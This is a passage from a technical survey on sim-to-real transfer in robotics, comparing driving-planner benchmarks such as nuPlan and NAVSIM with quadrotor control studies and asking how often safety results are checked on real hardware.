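| Moves over as the human did, then slows to 6 m/s for a pedestrian | continues at 9 m/s and hits the policy's car after 1.8 seconds | slows one second later and ends up 1 m behind |

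In the first row, the replay misses a crash because the second car brakes for a signal that the policy never gave. In the second row, the replay produces a crash that would not have happened, which penalizes the policy for driving cautiously.

nuPlan's scoring avoids some of the second error by not blaming a planner for collisions from behind. The drawback is that a car which brakes hard for no reason also escapes blame.

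### Traffic that reacts

Waymax and nuPlan can also make the recorded cars react, using the intelligent driver model (IDM). This standard rule sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle in front and the closing speed Δv:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the car would travel at on an empty road, and s\* is its target gap. That gap depends on a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T, a normal acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b.

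IDM fixes the second row of the table, since the second car now slows down for the one in front, but it doesn't fix the first. For example, the minimum distance might be 2 metres, the time gap 1.5 seconds, the acceleration 1 and the braking rate 2 metres per second squared, and v₀ 15 metres per second. The formula then makes the second car brake at about 32 metres per second squared when the policy cuts in. Unless the simulator caps the braking, the second car avoids the crash by braking at more than three times the acceleration of gravity, which is far beyond what a car's tyres can deliver.

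A policy can learn to rely on such cars. Fu and colleagues trained DQN, an RL algorithm that chooses from a fixed list of inputs, once with replayed cars and once with IDM cars. They then tested each policy in both kinds of traffic. The table gives the share of runs with a collision:

| | Tested with replayed cars | Tested with IDM cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with replayed cars | 8.7% | 4.9% |
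| Trained with IDM cars | 25.2% | 6.5% |

The policy trained among IDM cars collided almost four times as often when the other cars no longer made way for it. Fu and colleagues think it had little need to learn to avoid collisions because the other cars avoided them. The policy trained in replayed traffic did better in both tests, even though replayed cars respond less realistically than IDM cars. Neither column gives the true collision rate, because replay adds some crashes that a real driver would have prevented and IDM removes some that would have happened in real traffic.

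RL also had no clear advantage over imitation here. In tests with IDM cars, the best imitation policy collided in 4.6 percent of runs and left the road in 1.1 percent, while the better DQN policy collided in 4.9 percent and left the road in 4.3 percent. The DQN policy also drove more than twice as far along the route as the human had in the same time. Its reward penalized only collisions and leaving the road, so nothing discouraged it from speeding.

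Newer environments replace IDM with something closer to human behaviour. In *TorchDriveEnv* (2024), a learned model drives the other cars and reacts to the policy. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) puts people in control of some of the cars to interact with a planner, and saves the encounters as new test scenarios. A person can respond to a sudden cut-in as a driver would, but can't take part in the millions of steps that RL training needs.

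### Rule-based planners against learned ones

nuPlan tests planners, programs that output the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. A simple controller then steers the simulated car along that path. A planner's score in each scene is a product of penalties multiplied by a weighted average of safety margin, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort. Hitting another road user through its own fault, or leaving the road, gives the planner a score of zero for that scene.

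Karnchanachari and colleagues compared four planners in three ways. The first only measured how closely each planner's path matched the human driver's. In the other two, the planner drove, first among replayed cars and then among cars controlled by IDM.

| Planner | Match with the human path | Driving, replayed cars | Driving, IDM cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
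| IDM rule | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster planner, learned | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver, learned | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

UrbanDriver was by far the best at predicting what the human driver would do, but IDM, a rule that follows the lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, drove better. When a learned planner drives, its small errors add up until the car is in a position that never occurs in the training data.

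The IDM planner may have had an unfair advantage in the last column because the cars around it followed the same rule, but this can't be the whole explanation, since it also won among replayed cars. Still, the choice of traffic affects the ranking. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM cars with learned ones that interact more realistically. Rule-based planners lost the benefit they had gained from the simpler traffic, and learned planners did clearly better.

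In nuPlan's first public competition, the top four entries all combined learned and hand-written parts. The winner was mostly rule-based. It generated several paths along the lane, chose one by checking them for collisions and traffic-rule violations, and used a learned model only to adjust the later part of the plan.

The two learned planners in the table imitate human drivers, and the table includes no RL or MPC planners, so it doesn't show how either approach would compare with rule-based planners. Researchers also train planners with RL, as in *CaRL* (2025), which uses deliberately simple rewards.

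### Four seconds without feedback

nuPlan's planners receive the exact positions of nearby road users. A policy that drives from camera images is harder to test on recordings, because as soon as it leaves the human's path, the recorded images show the wrong view.

*NAVSIM* (2024) avoids this problem by never asking for a second image. The policy receives the real images up to one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. The simulator moves the car along this path among replayed traffic and calculates

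score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C)/12

NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user, 0.5 after hitting a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP measures progress, TTC is 1 if the car always keeps a safe time to collision, and C measures comfort. A safe and comfortable path with 80 percent of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 0.92.

Most ordinary driving is too easy for such a test. On the full dataset, a car that continued at the same speed in the same direction scored 79 percent, compared with 91 percent for the human drivers. NAVSIM therefore leaves out scenes that this rule can handle. On the remaining scenes, the rule scores about 21 percent, policies that use cameras or laser scanners score about 84, and humans score 95. A method that won the first competition later reached 91.

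A policy can score close to 98 percent for avoiding at-fault collisions and still be dangerous. TransFuser, one of the joint best policies in the original comparison, scored 97.7 percent, which means that at least 2.3 percent of its four-second plans ended in an at-fault collision, or about one every three minutes. This rate isn't a forecast for real driving, because the test scenes are harder than average and the policy can't correct its plan.

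*NAVSIM* also tested whether its four-second scores predict performance on longer drives. Across 151 planners and 396 scenes, its score was a better predictor of nuPlan's score for 15 seconds of driving than the usual measure, distance from the human's path. This also held within each type of planner. But the study compares one simulator with another, and both use the same recordings. *NAVSIM* also warns that a high score does not always mean good driving over a longer run. *BLUE* (2026) likewise notes that the test leaves out long interactions and errors that build up.

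The current version of the benchmark also scores traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) combines it with HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs streets in 3D from camera images. HUGSIM can render the view from wherever the policy takes the car, so the policy can keep correcting its path, and the other cars react. The paper calls its HUGSIM tests "zero-shot" because the policies were trained only on NAVSIM data. The tests measure transfer from one simulator to another and don't involve a real car.

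### Does simulated safety carry over to real vehicles?

None of the papers that introduced MetaDrive, CommonRoad-RL, SafeBench, Waymax, nuPlan and NAVSIM compares a policy's collision rate in simulation with its collision rate in a real car. Li and colleagues do warn that a policy trained in MetaDrive could cause accidents in a real vehicle, and Xu and colleagues want tests on a track before any use on roads.

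Li and colleagues provide some evidence on a smaller step, from generated roads to recorded ones. They trained PPO policies on MetaDrive's generated roads and tested them on 100 scenes recorded by Waymo. Training on more generated roads improved the policies on new generated roads but not on the recorded ones. When they mixed the two kinds in training, a larger share of recorded scenes led to more successful trips on recorded roads. More variety in the training roads therefore helped only when those roads resembled the test roads.

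Even planners trained on real recordings transfer poorly between cities. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver on data from Las Vegas alone. When the other cars replayed their recorded movements, it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.49 in Boston, 0.39 in Pittsburgh and 0.23 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. These tests used a simulated car, so they cover differences in roads and traffic but not in tyres, brakes, sensors or delays.

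Small racing cars are a cheap way to test those remaining differences. RoboRacer, formerly F1TENTH, is a research platform with cars about one-tenth of full size and a matching open-source simulator. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (2025) surveys the work on it. Researchers have been moving policies from simulation to small racing cars for several years, including by zero-shot transfer in an earlier study cited by *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026). *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) uses RL in which the agent keeps learning. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) trains the policy on the car itself, which reduces the need for an accurate simulator.

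A small car is a demanding test of the control loop. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, a half-metre car at 5 metres per second travels half its own length before it responds, while a five-metre car at 15 metres per second travels less than a sixth of its length. But success on a racetrack is weak evidence of safety in traffic. A race has no pedestrians, junctions or traffic lights, and the goal is to drive close to the limit of grip, which a safe driver on a public road avoids.

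Full-size cars have also driven with RL. Karnchanachari and colleagues cite a 2007 project in which a real car learned to drive in 20 minutes and a 2019 project in which one learned in a day. Because the learning took place on the car, these projects show that RL can control a real car, but not that a simulator predicts how safely it will drive. Fu and colleagues cite a 2020 project that used simulation to train a policy for real-world driving. One successful transfer doesn't show whether the safest policy in a simulator is also the safest on the road. Researchers would have to run several policies in both settings and compare their safety rankings to find out.

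Such a comparison requires a lot of driving because dangerous situations are rare. If one occurs every 30,000 miles, a car would have to drive about 300,000 miles to encounter ten, and a study of ten policies would need three million miles. Researchers could count more frequent events, such as hard braking or drifting out of the lane, but would then have to show that these predict crashes. On a test track, they can stage the rare events with a dummy in place of the cyclist and check whether the car stops where the simulator predicted. This tests the brakes, the sensors and the delay, but a dummy on a fixed path, like a replayed car, doesn't react to the car being tested.

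## Moving a controller from the simulator to a real quadrotor

Comparing simulated with real behaviour is much cheaper for a small quadrotor than for a car. A crash usually breaks a propeller or a motor, and a motion-capture system can record every flight. In 2022, researchers behind safe-control-gym ran a competition at IROS, a large robotics conference. Teams designed controllers in the simulator, and the organizers flew them on a Crazyflie quadrotor in Toronto. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the software, the entries and the results.

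### Gates, obstacles and five levels

The drone had to pass through a series of gates in a given order, then reach a target and hover there, without touching anything or leaving the arena. Its controller received the drone's position and orientation, but only the approximate position of the next gate until the drone was half a metre away. At one metre per second, that leaves half a second, or 15 commands at the competition's rate of 30 per second.

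| Level | Mass and inertia | Gates and obstacles | New conditions each episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | known | fixed | no |
| 1 | randomized | fixed | no |
| 2 | randomized | randomized | no |
| 3 | randomized | randomized | yes |
| Real drone | whatever the drone has | randomized | no |

A run succeeded only if it had no collisions or constraint violations, and the organizers ranked successful runs by time. A second ranking covered efficiency, meaning flight time over all episodes plus any computing time spent on learning. At each level, the top three in each ranking received 20, 10 and 5 points.

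### Running the drone's own firmware in the simulator

The teams' controllers did not command the motors directly. They sent references to the firmware, the program that runs on the drone itself. Firmware can change a command or limit how often the drone acts on it, and an idealized simulator would miss this. Teetaert and colleagues therefore connected the real firmware code to safe-control-gym. The control loop then works like this:

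1. The team's controller sends a position, velocity, acceleration and heading, 30 times per second.
2. The firmware's tracking controller, called the Mellinger controller, turns them into motor commands.
3. In simulation, a formula converts the motor commands into thrust and PyBullet moves the drone. On hardware, the motors turn.
4. PyBullet or the motion-capture system returns the new position.

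Only the last two steps differ between simulation and hardware, and a team's code could move from one to the other unchanged. To check how closely the simulator matched the real quadrotor, Teetaert and colleagues flew seven test controllers 30 times each. The real and simulated paths differed by less than 5 centimetres on average, over flights from under 2 to over 10 metres long.

Running the real firmware does not guarantee such a close match. Schuck and colleagues tested CrazySim, another simulator that runs Crazyflie firmware, on a circle flown in nine seconds. Its path was about 10 centimetres from the real one, compared with 5 for gym-pybullet-drones and 2 for Crazyflow. The drone in CrazySim crashed on a faster circle. All the simulators had the real drone's mass and inertia, so a close match also requires the rest of the physics to be right.

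### Why the top three teams planned a path and corrected it

All three finalists planned a path through the approximate gate positions and adjusted it when the exact ones arrived.

Team USTC, from the University of Science and Technology of China, joined its waypoints with smooth polynomials. Within half a metre of a gate, it shifted the reference by

(1 − d/d₀) × (true gate position − expected position)

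where d is the drone's distance from the expected gate position and d₀ is that distance when the correction began. If the gate is 10 centimetres further left than expected, the reference has moved 5 centimetres left when the drone is halfway there. The team also trained a small recurrent network on 16 simulated flights to estimate errors in the drone's mass. A wrong mass had made the drone fly at the wrong height, as it did with the PD rule, and the network could usually correct this after two or three seconds.

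Team Ekuflie, from the software company Ekumen Labs, used contouring control, the form of MPC from the drone race. The team planned a fast path once per episode and sent the firmware the states that MPC predicted, to use as references. If the solver failed, a slower controller took over.

Team H², three engineers from Singapore, calculated polynomial paths directly from formulas and replaced the last stretch of the path when a gate's position became known. When the drone fell behind, they slowed the path's schedule. This avoids the weakness of timed paths that Song and colleagues found in their racing study.

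| Team | Time in simulation | Time on the real drone | Points for safety and speed | Points for efficiency | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H² | 11.1 s (own tests) | about 11 s | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Ekuflie | 10–11.5 s (level 3) | about 21 s | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| USTC | 9.7 s (levels 0 and 1), 11.6–12.5 s (levels 2 and 3) | 15.9 s | 60 | 25 | 85 |

H² won on efficiency. Across all five levels it had the fewest points of the three for safety and speed, although it came first on the real drone. Ekuflie led in the harder simulated levels but fell to third on hardware, probably because its MPC took too long to compute. The delay didn't affect its simulated results because the simulator paused until the MPC finished. Teetaert and colleagues plan to enforce a time limit in future.

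The competition rules partly explain why none of the top three teams used RL to fly. The firmware required references, which a planner naturally produces, and teams lost points for time spent learning. One participant complained about this penalty, and another thought RL was less likely to succeed than classical control on this task.

The gap between simulated and real paths was also larger for the finalists than for the seven test controllers. Each finalist flew ten simulated and ten real runs. Ekuflie had the smallest gap, with an RMSE of 21, 19 and 7 centimetres along the three axes, or 29 centimetres in total. H² had a similar gap while flying about twice as fast. Much of the gap may come from delay, because a drone flying at one metre per second on exactly the right path is 30 centimetres off if it is 0.3 seconds late. USTC's real drone ended up a few seconds behind its simulated one.

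### What the firmware does to the measured gap

A tracking controller compensates for part of the simulator's error, so the same modelling error can produce very different gaps between simulation and hardware, depending on the controller beneath the planner. Suppose the simulated quadrotor weighs 27 grams and the real one 30. With a fixed thrust that keeps the simulated drone hovering, the real one drops 49 centimetres in the first second and keeps sinking. With the earlier PD rule, it settles 11 centimetres too low. Adding an integral term brings it back to the right height.

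The competition's figure of under 5 centimetres reflects the planner and firmware working together, so it is weak evidence about how a policy that commands the motors directly would transfer to a real quadrotor.

*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two low-level controllers that carry out the commands of an RL policy for righting a fallen drone. One is a simple proportional controller, and the other is INDI, which corrects commands using measured accelerations. The paper similarly concludes that INDI compensates for part of the mismatch between simulation and hardware.

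Gronauer, who created Bullet-Safety-Gym without hardware trials, later tested the effect of the command level on real drones. In *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors* (2022), Gronauer, Kissel and colleagues trained policies that commanded the motors, the drone's turning rates or its tilt. A PID controller on the drone converted turning-rate and tilt commands into motor commands. The team tested zero-shot transfer, running the policies on the real drone without retraining or adjusting them.

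### Fitting the simulator to the drone

Before they could train these policies, Gronauer and colleagues needed suitable simulator settings. System identification means estimating a plant's parameters from measurements. An engineer can weigh a drone, but its motor lag and delay are easier to estimate from flight data:

1. Fly the drone with an ordinary controller and record its states and commands, here for about an hour.
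2. Start the simulator from a recorded state and give it the same commands for 10 to 50 steps.
3. Measure how far the simulated states drift from the recorded ones.
4. Change the parameters and repeat, keeping those that give the smallest difference.

The last step used Bayesian optimization, which chooses promising values to try next, with a limit of 250 trials. The longest simulated stretches gave a maximum thrust of 1.72 times the drone's weight, a motor time constant of 0.10 seconds and a delay of 18 milliseconds.

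A controller can command too little thrust on a real drone if the simulator overestimates the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio. Tayal lists a ratio of 2.25 for a Crazyflie, and a simulated drone with that ratio hovers at 44 percent of maximum thrust. On a drone with a ratio of 1.72, the same command supports only 76 percent of the weight, so the drone accelerates downward at 2.3 metres per second squared.

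Gronauer and colleagues then trained 81 policies with different simulated motor lags and delays and flew each one three times, for up to 20 seconds per flight. Policies that commanded the motors directly flew well when the simulated lag and delay were close to the estimates or somewhat longer. They often failed outside that range, and did worst with no simulated delay. Policies that commanded turning rates tolerated wrong settings best. Those that commanded tilt did worst overall, possibly because they acted only 25 times per second.

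### Five choices that helped an RL policy fly

Later studies have mostly used the same middle level, where the policy commands the total thrust and three turning rates. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy...*, used it for SimpleFlight, a set of training choices for PPO. They changed one choice at a time and tested most of the resulting policies on a real Crazyflie flying a figure eight. Five choices mattered:

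- **What the policy observes.** It receives its speed, the next ten reference points and its orientation as a rotation matrix. Replacing the matrix with a quaternion, a more compact description of orientation, made tracking in simulation about 64 percent worse.
- **What the critic observes.** During training, the network that estimates future reward also receives the time. Giving the time to the policy too raised its simulated error on long flights, because the clock ran past any value it had seen in training.
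- **Smooth commands.** A penalty on the change from one command to the next gave an error of 2.8 centimetres at normal speed. Penalizing large commands gave 6.6. Smoothing the commands with a filter failed at every speed.
- **System identification with selective randomization.** Parameters should be measured where possible, with randomization only where it helps.
- **Large training batches.** Bigger batches kept improving real flights after the simulated results had levelled off.

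The penalty on changes discourages the abrupt switches in thrust that work only on simulated motors.

### When randomization helped

To separate measurement from randomization, Chen and colleagues varied one parameter at a time. With all the measured values and no randomization, the error on the real drone was 2.8 centimetres. The table gives the error in centimetres after each change:

| Parameter | Simulated value 30% too high | 30% too high, then randomized by ±30% | Measured, then randomized by ±10% | Measured, then randomized by ±30% |
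| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | failed | failed | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Moment of inertia | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Motor time constant | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Thrust coefficient | 10.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Randomizing any of the well-measured parameters made the controller perform worse, presumably because the policy had to handle drones it would never fly. Randomization helped only when the thrust coefficient, which converts rotor speed into thrust, was wrong. In that case, it cut the error from 10.7 to 3.5 centimetres.

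Randomizing the mass by ±30 percent during training did not make up for an estimate that was 30 percent too high, even though the range included the true mass. Chen and colleagues don't explain why. Mass is, however, the easiest parameter to measure. They flew only one of their three trained policies for each setting, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Schuck and colleagues also found that randomization can be unnecessary when the model is well measured. They trained a tracking policy without it in 1.56 seconds, and the policy kept a real drone within a centimetre of its path.

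### How much better SimpleFlight flew

SimpleFlight cut the tracking error by more than half against two earlier RL methods on the Crazyflie. The entries are average errors in centimetres:

| Path | Fly | DATT | SimpleFlight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figure eight, up to 0.6 m/s | 9.3 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Figure eight, up to 1.6 m/s | 18.1 | failed | 2.8 |
| Figure eight, up to 2.5 m/s | 28.2 | failed | 5.1 |
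| Random smooth paths | 28.9 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Five-pointed star at 1 m/s | failed | 14.6 | 4.5 |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the comparison may not be entirely fair, because the methods used different simulators, inputs and outputs. Fly commands the motors directly, which needed the most accurate simulator in Gronauer's flights. Chen and colleagues also compared SimpleFlight with a tuned MPC controller on a larger drone. MPC's error was slightly lower on the slow figure eight (1.1 centimetres against 1.4), but SimpleFlight's was lower on the fast one (7.7 against 11.7).

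### Choosing what the policy observes

Giving a controller more information does not always help. In *The Power of Input*, Dionigi, Costante and Loianno (2024) trained policies with eight sets of observations and flew those that learned the task. Every policy received its previous command and the drone's position error, with a history of ten readings. Some also received the drone's orientation, its turning rates or both. The position error was relative to either the room or the drone's body.

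Two policies never learned to fly. Their inputs included the target's position in the room but not the direction the drone was facing. Without that direction, a policy might not be able to determine which way to tilt to reach a target a metre to the north.

The table gives the RMSE in centimetres, averaged over the three axes, for some of the others and for a PID controller tuned on the drone:

| Controller | Hover | Ellipse | Ellipse at twice the speed |
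| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room position, orientation | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Room position, orientation, turning rates | 4.6 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Position relative to the body only | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Position relative to the body, orientation, turning rates | 3.7 | 5.1 | 10.7 |
| PID | 1.5 | 3.2 | 8.5 |

The policies given the most information did worst. Dionigi and colleagues think the larger input made learning harder. The PID controller hovered best, but several policies beat it on the faster paths.

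They also found that adding speed to the policy's inputs made tracking worse, while SimpleFlight needed it. This is probably because their policy receives a history of readings and can infer speed from the series of positions, but SimpleFlight's policy receives only the current reading. Both studies agree that a rotation matrix works better than a quaternion for representing orientation.

### Flying outdoors without motion capture

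Cameras on the laboratory walls gave most of these drones almost perfect position measurements. In *A General Infrastructure and Workflow for Quadrotor Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present AirGym, which they built for policies that fly outdoors using the drone's own sensors. Their quadrotor measures 15 centimetres between opposite motors and carries a depth camera and a small computer.

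AirGym handles the firmware much as the competition did. The drone runs PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and Huang and colleagues copied its controller's logic and settings into the simulator. They also approximated thrust as a linear function of rotor speed near hover and estimated the hover throttle from real flights. If the line is the tangent at hover, a rotor speed 20 percent above its hover value gives a thrust of 1.40 times the drone's weight instead of 1.44. At 50 percent above, the error grows to a quarter of the weight, so the approximation suits gentle flight better than aggressive flight.

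The platform has five tasks: hovering, tracking a path, hitting a balloon, dodging a moving object and navigating unknown surroundings. In one outdoor flight, the drone tried to dodge a football moving at about 15 metres per second, using only its own sensors. The policies use measurements relative to the drone, so they don't need its exact position in the world.

### Flight results from 2026

Zero-shot flights have become common, but the gap between simulation and hardware still varies widely. In *GzDRL* (2026), a policy followed nine paths on a real quadrotor with an average error of 20.2 centimetres, several times the error SimpleFlight had on the slower paths it flew. The drones and paths differed, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

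*ASTER* (2026) compares simulated and real flights of a quadrotor carrying a hanging load. A single loop took 0.98 seconds in simulation and 1.34 on hardware, 37 percent longer. A double loop took 2.87 seconds in simulation and 3.14 on hardware, 9 percent longer. The top speeds differed by at most 6 percent, so they can match closely even when completion times differ much more.

Researchers also combine the methods above. *E2E-Fly* (2026) reports a close match between simulated and real responses after system identification, delay compensation, randomization and sensor noise modelling. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), the controller follows paths in real flight using a model of the drone's motion learned entirely in simulation.

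### Small errors and broken limits

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a Toronto thesis on safe-control-gym, treats transfer as one of three safety metrics, alongside constraint satisfaction and robustness. But researchers often measure transfer as tracking error, which can hide whether the error is in the direction that matters for safety.

In *GzDRL*'s flights, for example, the RMSE was 26.2 centimetres overall and 2.9 centimetres vertically. The drone might have stayed below a ceiling 10 centimetres above its path. It could have hit a wall 10 centimetres to the side if enough of the horizontal error was sideways drift rather than lateness along the path. SimpleFlight's tracking error leaves out height, so it can't be used to detect a ceiling violation.

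| Work | Main result on the real drone | What it recorded about limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IROS competition | completion time and difference from simulation | any collision or violation made a run fail, but there is no violation rate for real flights |
| Gronauer and colleagues | flight time | flights failed if the drone strayed more than 25 cm or became unstable |
| SimpleFlight | horizontal tracking error | failed flights |
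| Dionigi and colleagues | tracking error | no constraint violations counted |

Dionigi and colleagues pushed their policies to failure by having the drone follow a circular path at increasing speed until it was more than 50 centimetres from its target. The policies reached between 0.73 and 1.21 metres per second. The researchers ran this test only in simulation because it could have damaged the drone. This risk gives researchers the most reason to avoid hardware tests in the situations that matter most for safety.

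Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a real Crazyflie with policies from their work on safety filters. The violation rates listed with those flights range from 47.7 percent with one standard method to 2.7 percent with a filter, but they are for training and don't show how often the finished policies broke a limit in flight.

In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a safety filter steered a real quadrotor through a hallway full of obstacles while the only command was to fly forward at one metre per second. The quadrotor satisfied every original constraint throughout the flight and stopped at a dead end. The filter's combined barrier function sometimes fell slightly below zero, which the paper attributes to modelling errors and changing observations.

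The most direct test of a trained policy comes from Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*. Instead of a budget for the sum of costs, they limit a quantity close to the worst cost in the flight:

C = (1/κ) log[(1/T) Σ exp(κcₜ)]

cₜ is the cost at step t, which rises as the drone nears an obstacle, and T is the number of steps. With κ = 20 and T = 300, one step with a cost of 1 and 299 with a cost of 0 give C = 0.71, while their average is only 0.003. A brief collision therefore still raises C substantially when hundreds of other steps are safe.

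In 10,240 simulated trials, the policy always reached its goal and collided in 0.44 percent of cases. Tan and colleagues then tested it in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with the PX4 autopilot in the loop. The deepest intrusion into an obstacle in 100 flights was 9.7 centimetres. They repeated a tenth of those test cases on the real drone, and it never entered an obstacle. On a more crowded course of 12 legs, the drone reached every goal but entered an obstacle on one leg, by up to 8 centimetres.

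The obstacles were virtual cylinders represented by physical objects, and the measurement used the drone's centre of mass. If the cylinders had been solid, the drone would have hit one on that leg, and its propellers would have touched it before its centre did. One collision in 12 legs is compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from below 1 percent to 38 percent. Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles in training by a margin that covers the intrusions seen in the more detailed simulator. A margin of 10 centimetres would have covered the worst intrusion both in that simulator and on the real drone, but the drone's width would require a larger margin.

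## How often safety results are checked on hardware

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many safe-control papers test their safety results on a real machine. Surveys of neighbouring fields have found hardware experiments in between half and four-fifths of papers. For safe control, the evidence consists of general remarks in reviews, individual papers and a few competitions in which every entrant used the same robot.

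### What the founding papers tested

The papers that introduced safe-control-gym, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the Real-World RL suite report only simulation results, although all three are aimed at eventual use on real robots. The abstract of *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, the Toronto thesis on safe-control-gym, describes the aim of safe learning as deploying robots in real life. Gronauer wanted policies to be safe before anyone put them on a real machine, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues drew their list of challenges from real systems.

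Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) suggest in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safe-control-gym may suit research on transfer to real robots better than earlier suites, because it can simulate disturbances and varied physical parameters. This is a reason to expect better transfer but doesn't demonstrate it, since simulated disturbances help only if they resemble real ones.

Two of the teams that built these suites later flew real drones, in the 2022 IROS competition and in Gronauer's tests of zero-shot transfer, but neither repeated its original safety comparison on hardware. Nobody appears to have made a direct check, which would mean flying the controllers that Yuan and colleagues ranked on the "impossible" tracking task along the same path with the same limits, and comparing the violations with those in simulation.

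### What the surveys counted

In 2021, Brunke and colleagues came closest to counting how often safety results are checked on hardware. They sorted the work they reviewed into abstract numerical examples, robot simulations and real-world robot experiments. Research on certifying learned controllers, which includes safety filters, had the largest share of real-robot experiments, possibly because a safety filter protects the robot while the filter is being tested, whereas testing a new exploration method puts the robot at risk. Even in this area, most of the work was simulated.

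A bar chart shows the shares, and the text describes only the trends. The summary table lists the model type, safety properties, robustness and task for each of 84 works, but not whether the work used a real robot.

The October 2026 review by Schoellig and colleagues covers 182 papers from ten years of invited sessions on learning-based control at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. They counted topics, citations and the papers that had released code (38, or 20.9 percent). Their methods appendix describes no count of hardware experiments. Such a count would take more work than searching for code links with a program, because somebody has to read each paper to find out what its experiments ran on. They do note that neural networks trained to imitate an MPC controller have reached hardware in only a few applications, despite a lot of theory.

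Other reviews are less specific. Gu and colleagues write that most RL applications are "merely simulations" that ignore safety, and that some researchers have run real-world experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Control*, Memlikai and Tsintotas (2026) separate methods mostly confined to simulation from those partly ready for real drones, but they did not aim for a quantitative analysis.

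Proper counts of hardware experiments exist for neighbouring fields. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025) classifies 79 studies as simulation only, physical only, or hybrid, which means at least one experiment of each kind. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) counts real-robot experiments in 113 papers on robot hands. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews 110 papers on a method that tunes controllers in few trials. It uses the strictest definition of a hardware experiment, requiring every tuning trial to run on hardware.

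| Survey | Sample | What counts as hardware | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brunke and colleagues | 84 works on safe learning | a real-world robot experiment | trends only |
| Schoellig and colleagues | 182 papers on learning-based control | not defined | no count described |
| *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* | 79 studies from 2020 to 2024 | at least one experiment on a real robot | 38 of 79 (48%), of which 20 also used simulation |
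| *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* | 113 papers on robot hands | a reported real-robot experiment | 89 of 113 (79%) |
| *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* | 110 papers on controller tuning | every tuning trial runs on the machine | all 110, because the selection required it |

None of these percentages can be used as an estimate for safe control. The tuning review excluded papers without hardware, so it can't give a rate, but it shows that researchers are willing to learn on real machines when a method needs only a few trials. Some of the platforms are found in most robotics laboratories and mainly serve to show that a method, such as safe exploration, works on hardware in principle.

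A yes-or-no count would also be too generous. Under the hybrid definition, a paper that simulates ten thousand flights and then flies once counts the same as one that repeats its whole comparison on a drone. SimpleFlight would count as tested on hardware, but Chen and colleagues recorded its tracking error and failed flights, not broken limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) uses a finer scale with five levels, from simulation only, through limited and diverse laboratory tests, to limited and diverse use in the real world. For safe control, I would want to know four more things about each paper, which a future survey could record:

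- whether the real experiment measured constraint violations;
- how many runs it had;
- whether the competing controllers ran on the machine too;
- whether the simulated and real tests used the same limits.

### Five papers from 2026

Five papers on safe control of quadrotors or cart-poles illustrate current practice. They can't show how often researchers check safety results on hardware, because they are not a random sample and two come from the same group.

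| Paper | Plant | Results reported | Limits on the real machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues, July | cart-pole and 3D quadrotor | simulation | not tested |
| Tsai and colleagues, April | hovering quadrotor | simulation | not tested |
| Tsai and colleagues, September | hovering quadrotor | simulation | not tested |
| Vahs and colleagues | cart-pole, planar quadrotor, drone with a hanging weight | simulation and real flights | no collisions |
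| Tan and colleagues | quadrotor among obstacles | simulation and real flights | no intrusions in ten test cases, then one in a course of 12 legs |

Two of the four groups flew a real drone, and every cart-pole was simulated. Vahs and colleagues flew only their new controller and tested the controllers they compared it with in simulation. Elsewhere in the field, *Sim2CBF* (2026), a November paper on safety filters, acknowledges support for hardware experiments.

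The simulated papers show what a flight could add. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, learn the unknown part of the plant's motion and use a control barrier function to keep the plant safe. Because the learned model can be wrong, the controller accepts an input only if

G(x, u) − S ≥ 0

Here G is the amount by which the predicted next state satisfies the barrier condition, and S is a safety margin based on the prediction errors seen so far. If the controller is meant to be right 95 percent of the time, S is roughly the error that 95 percent of past predictions stayed below. S grows when the model predicts badly and shrinks when it predicts well.

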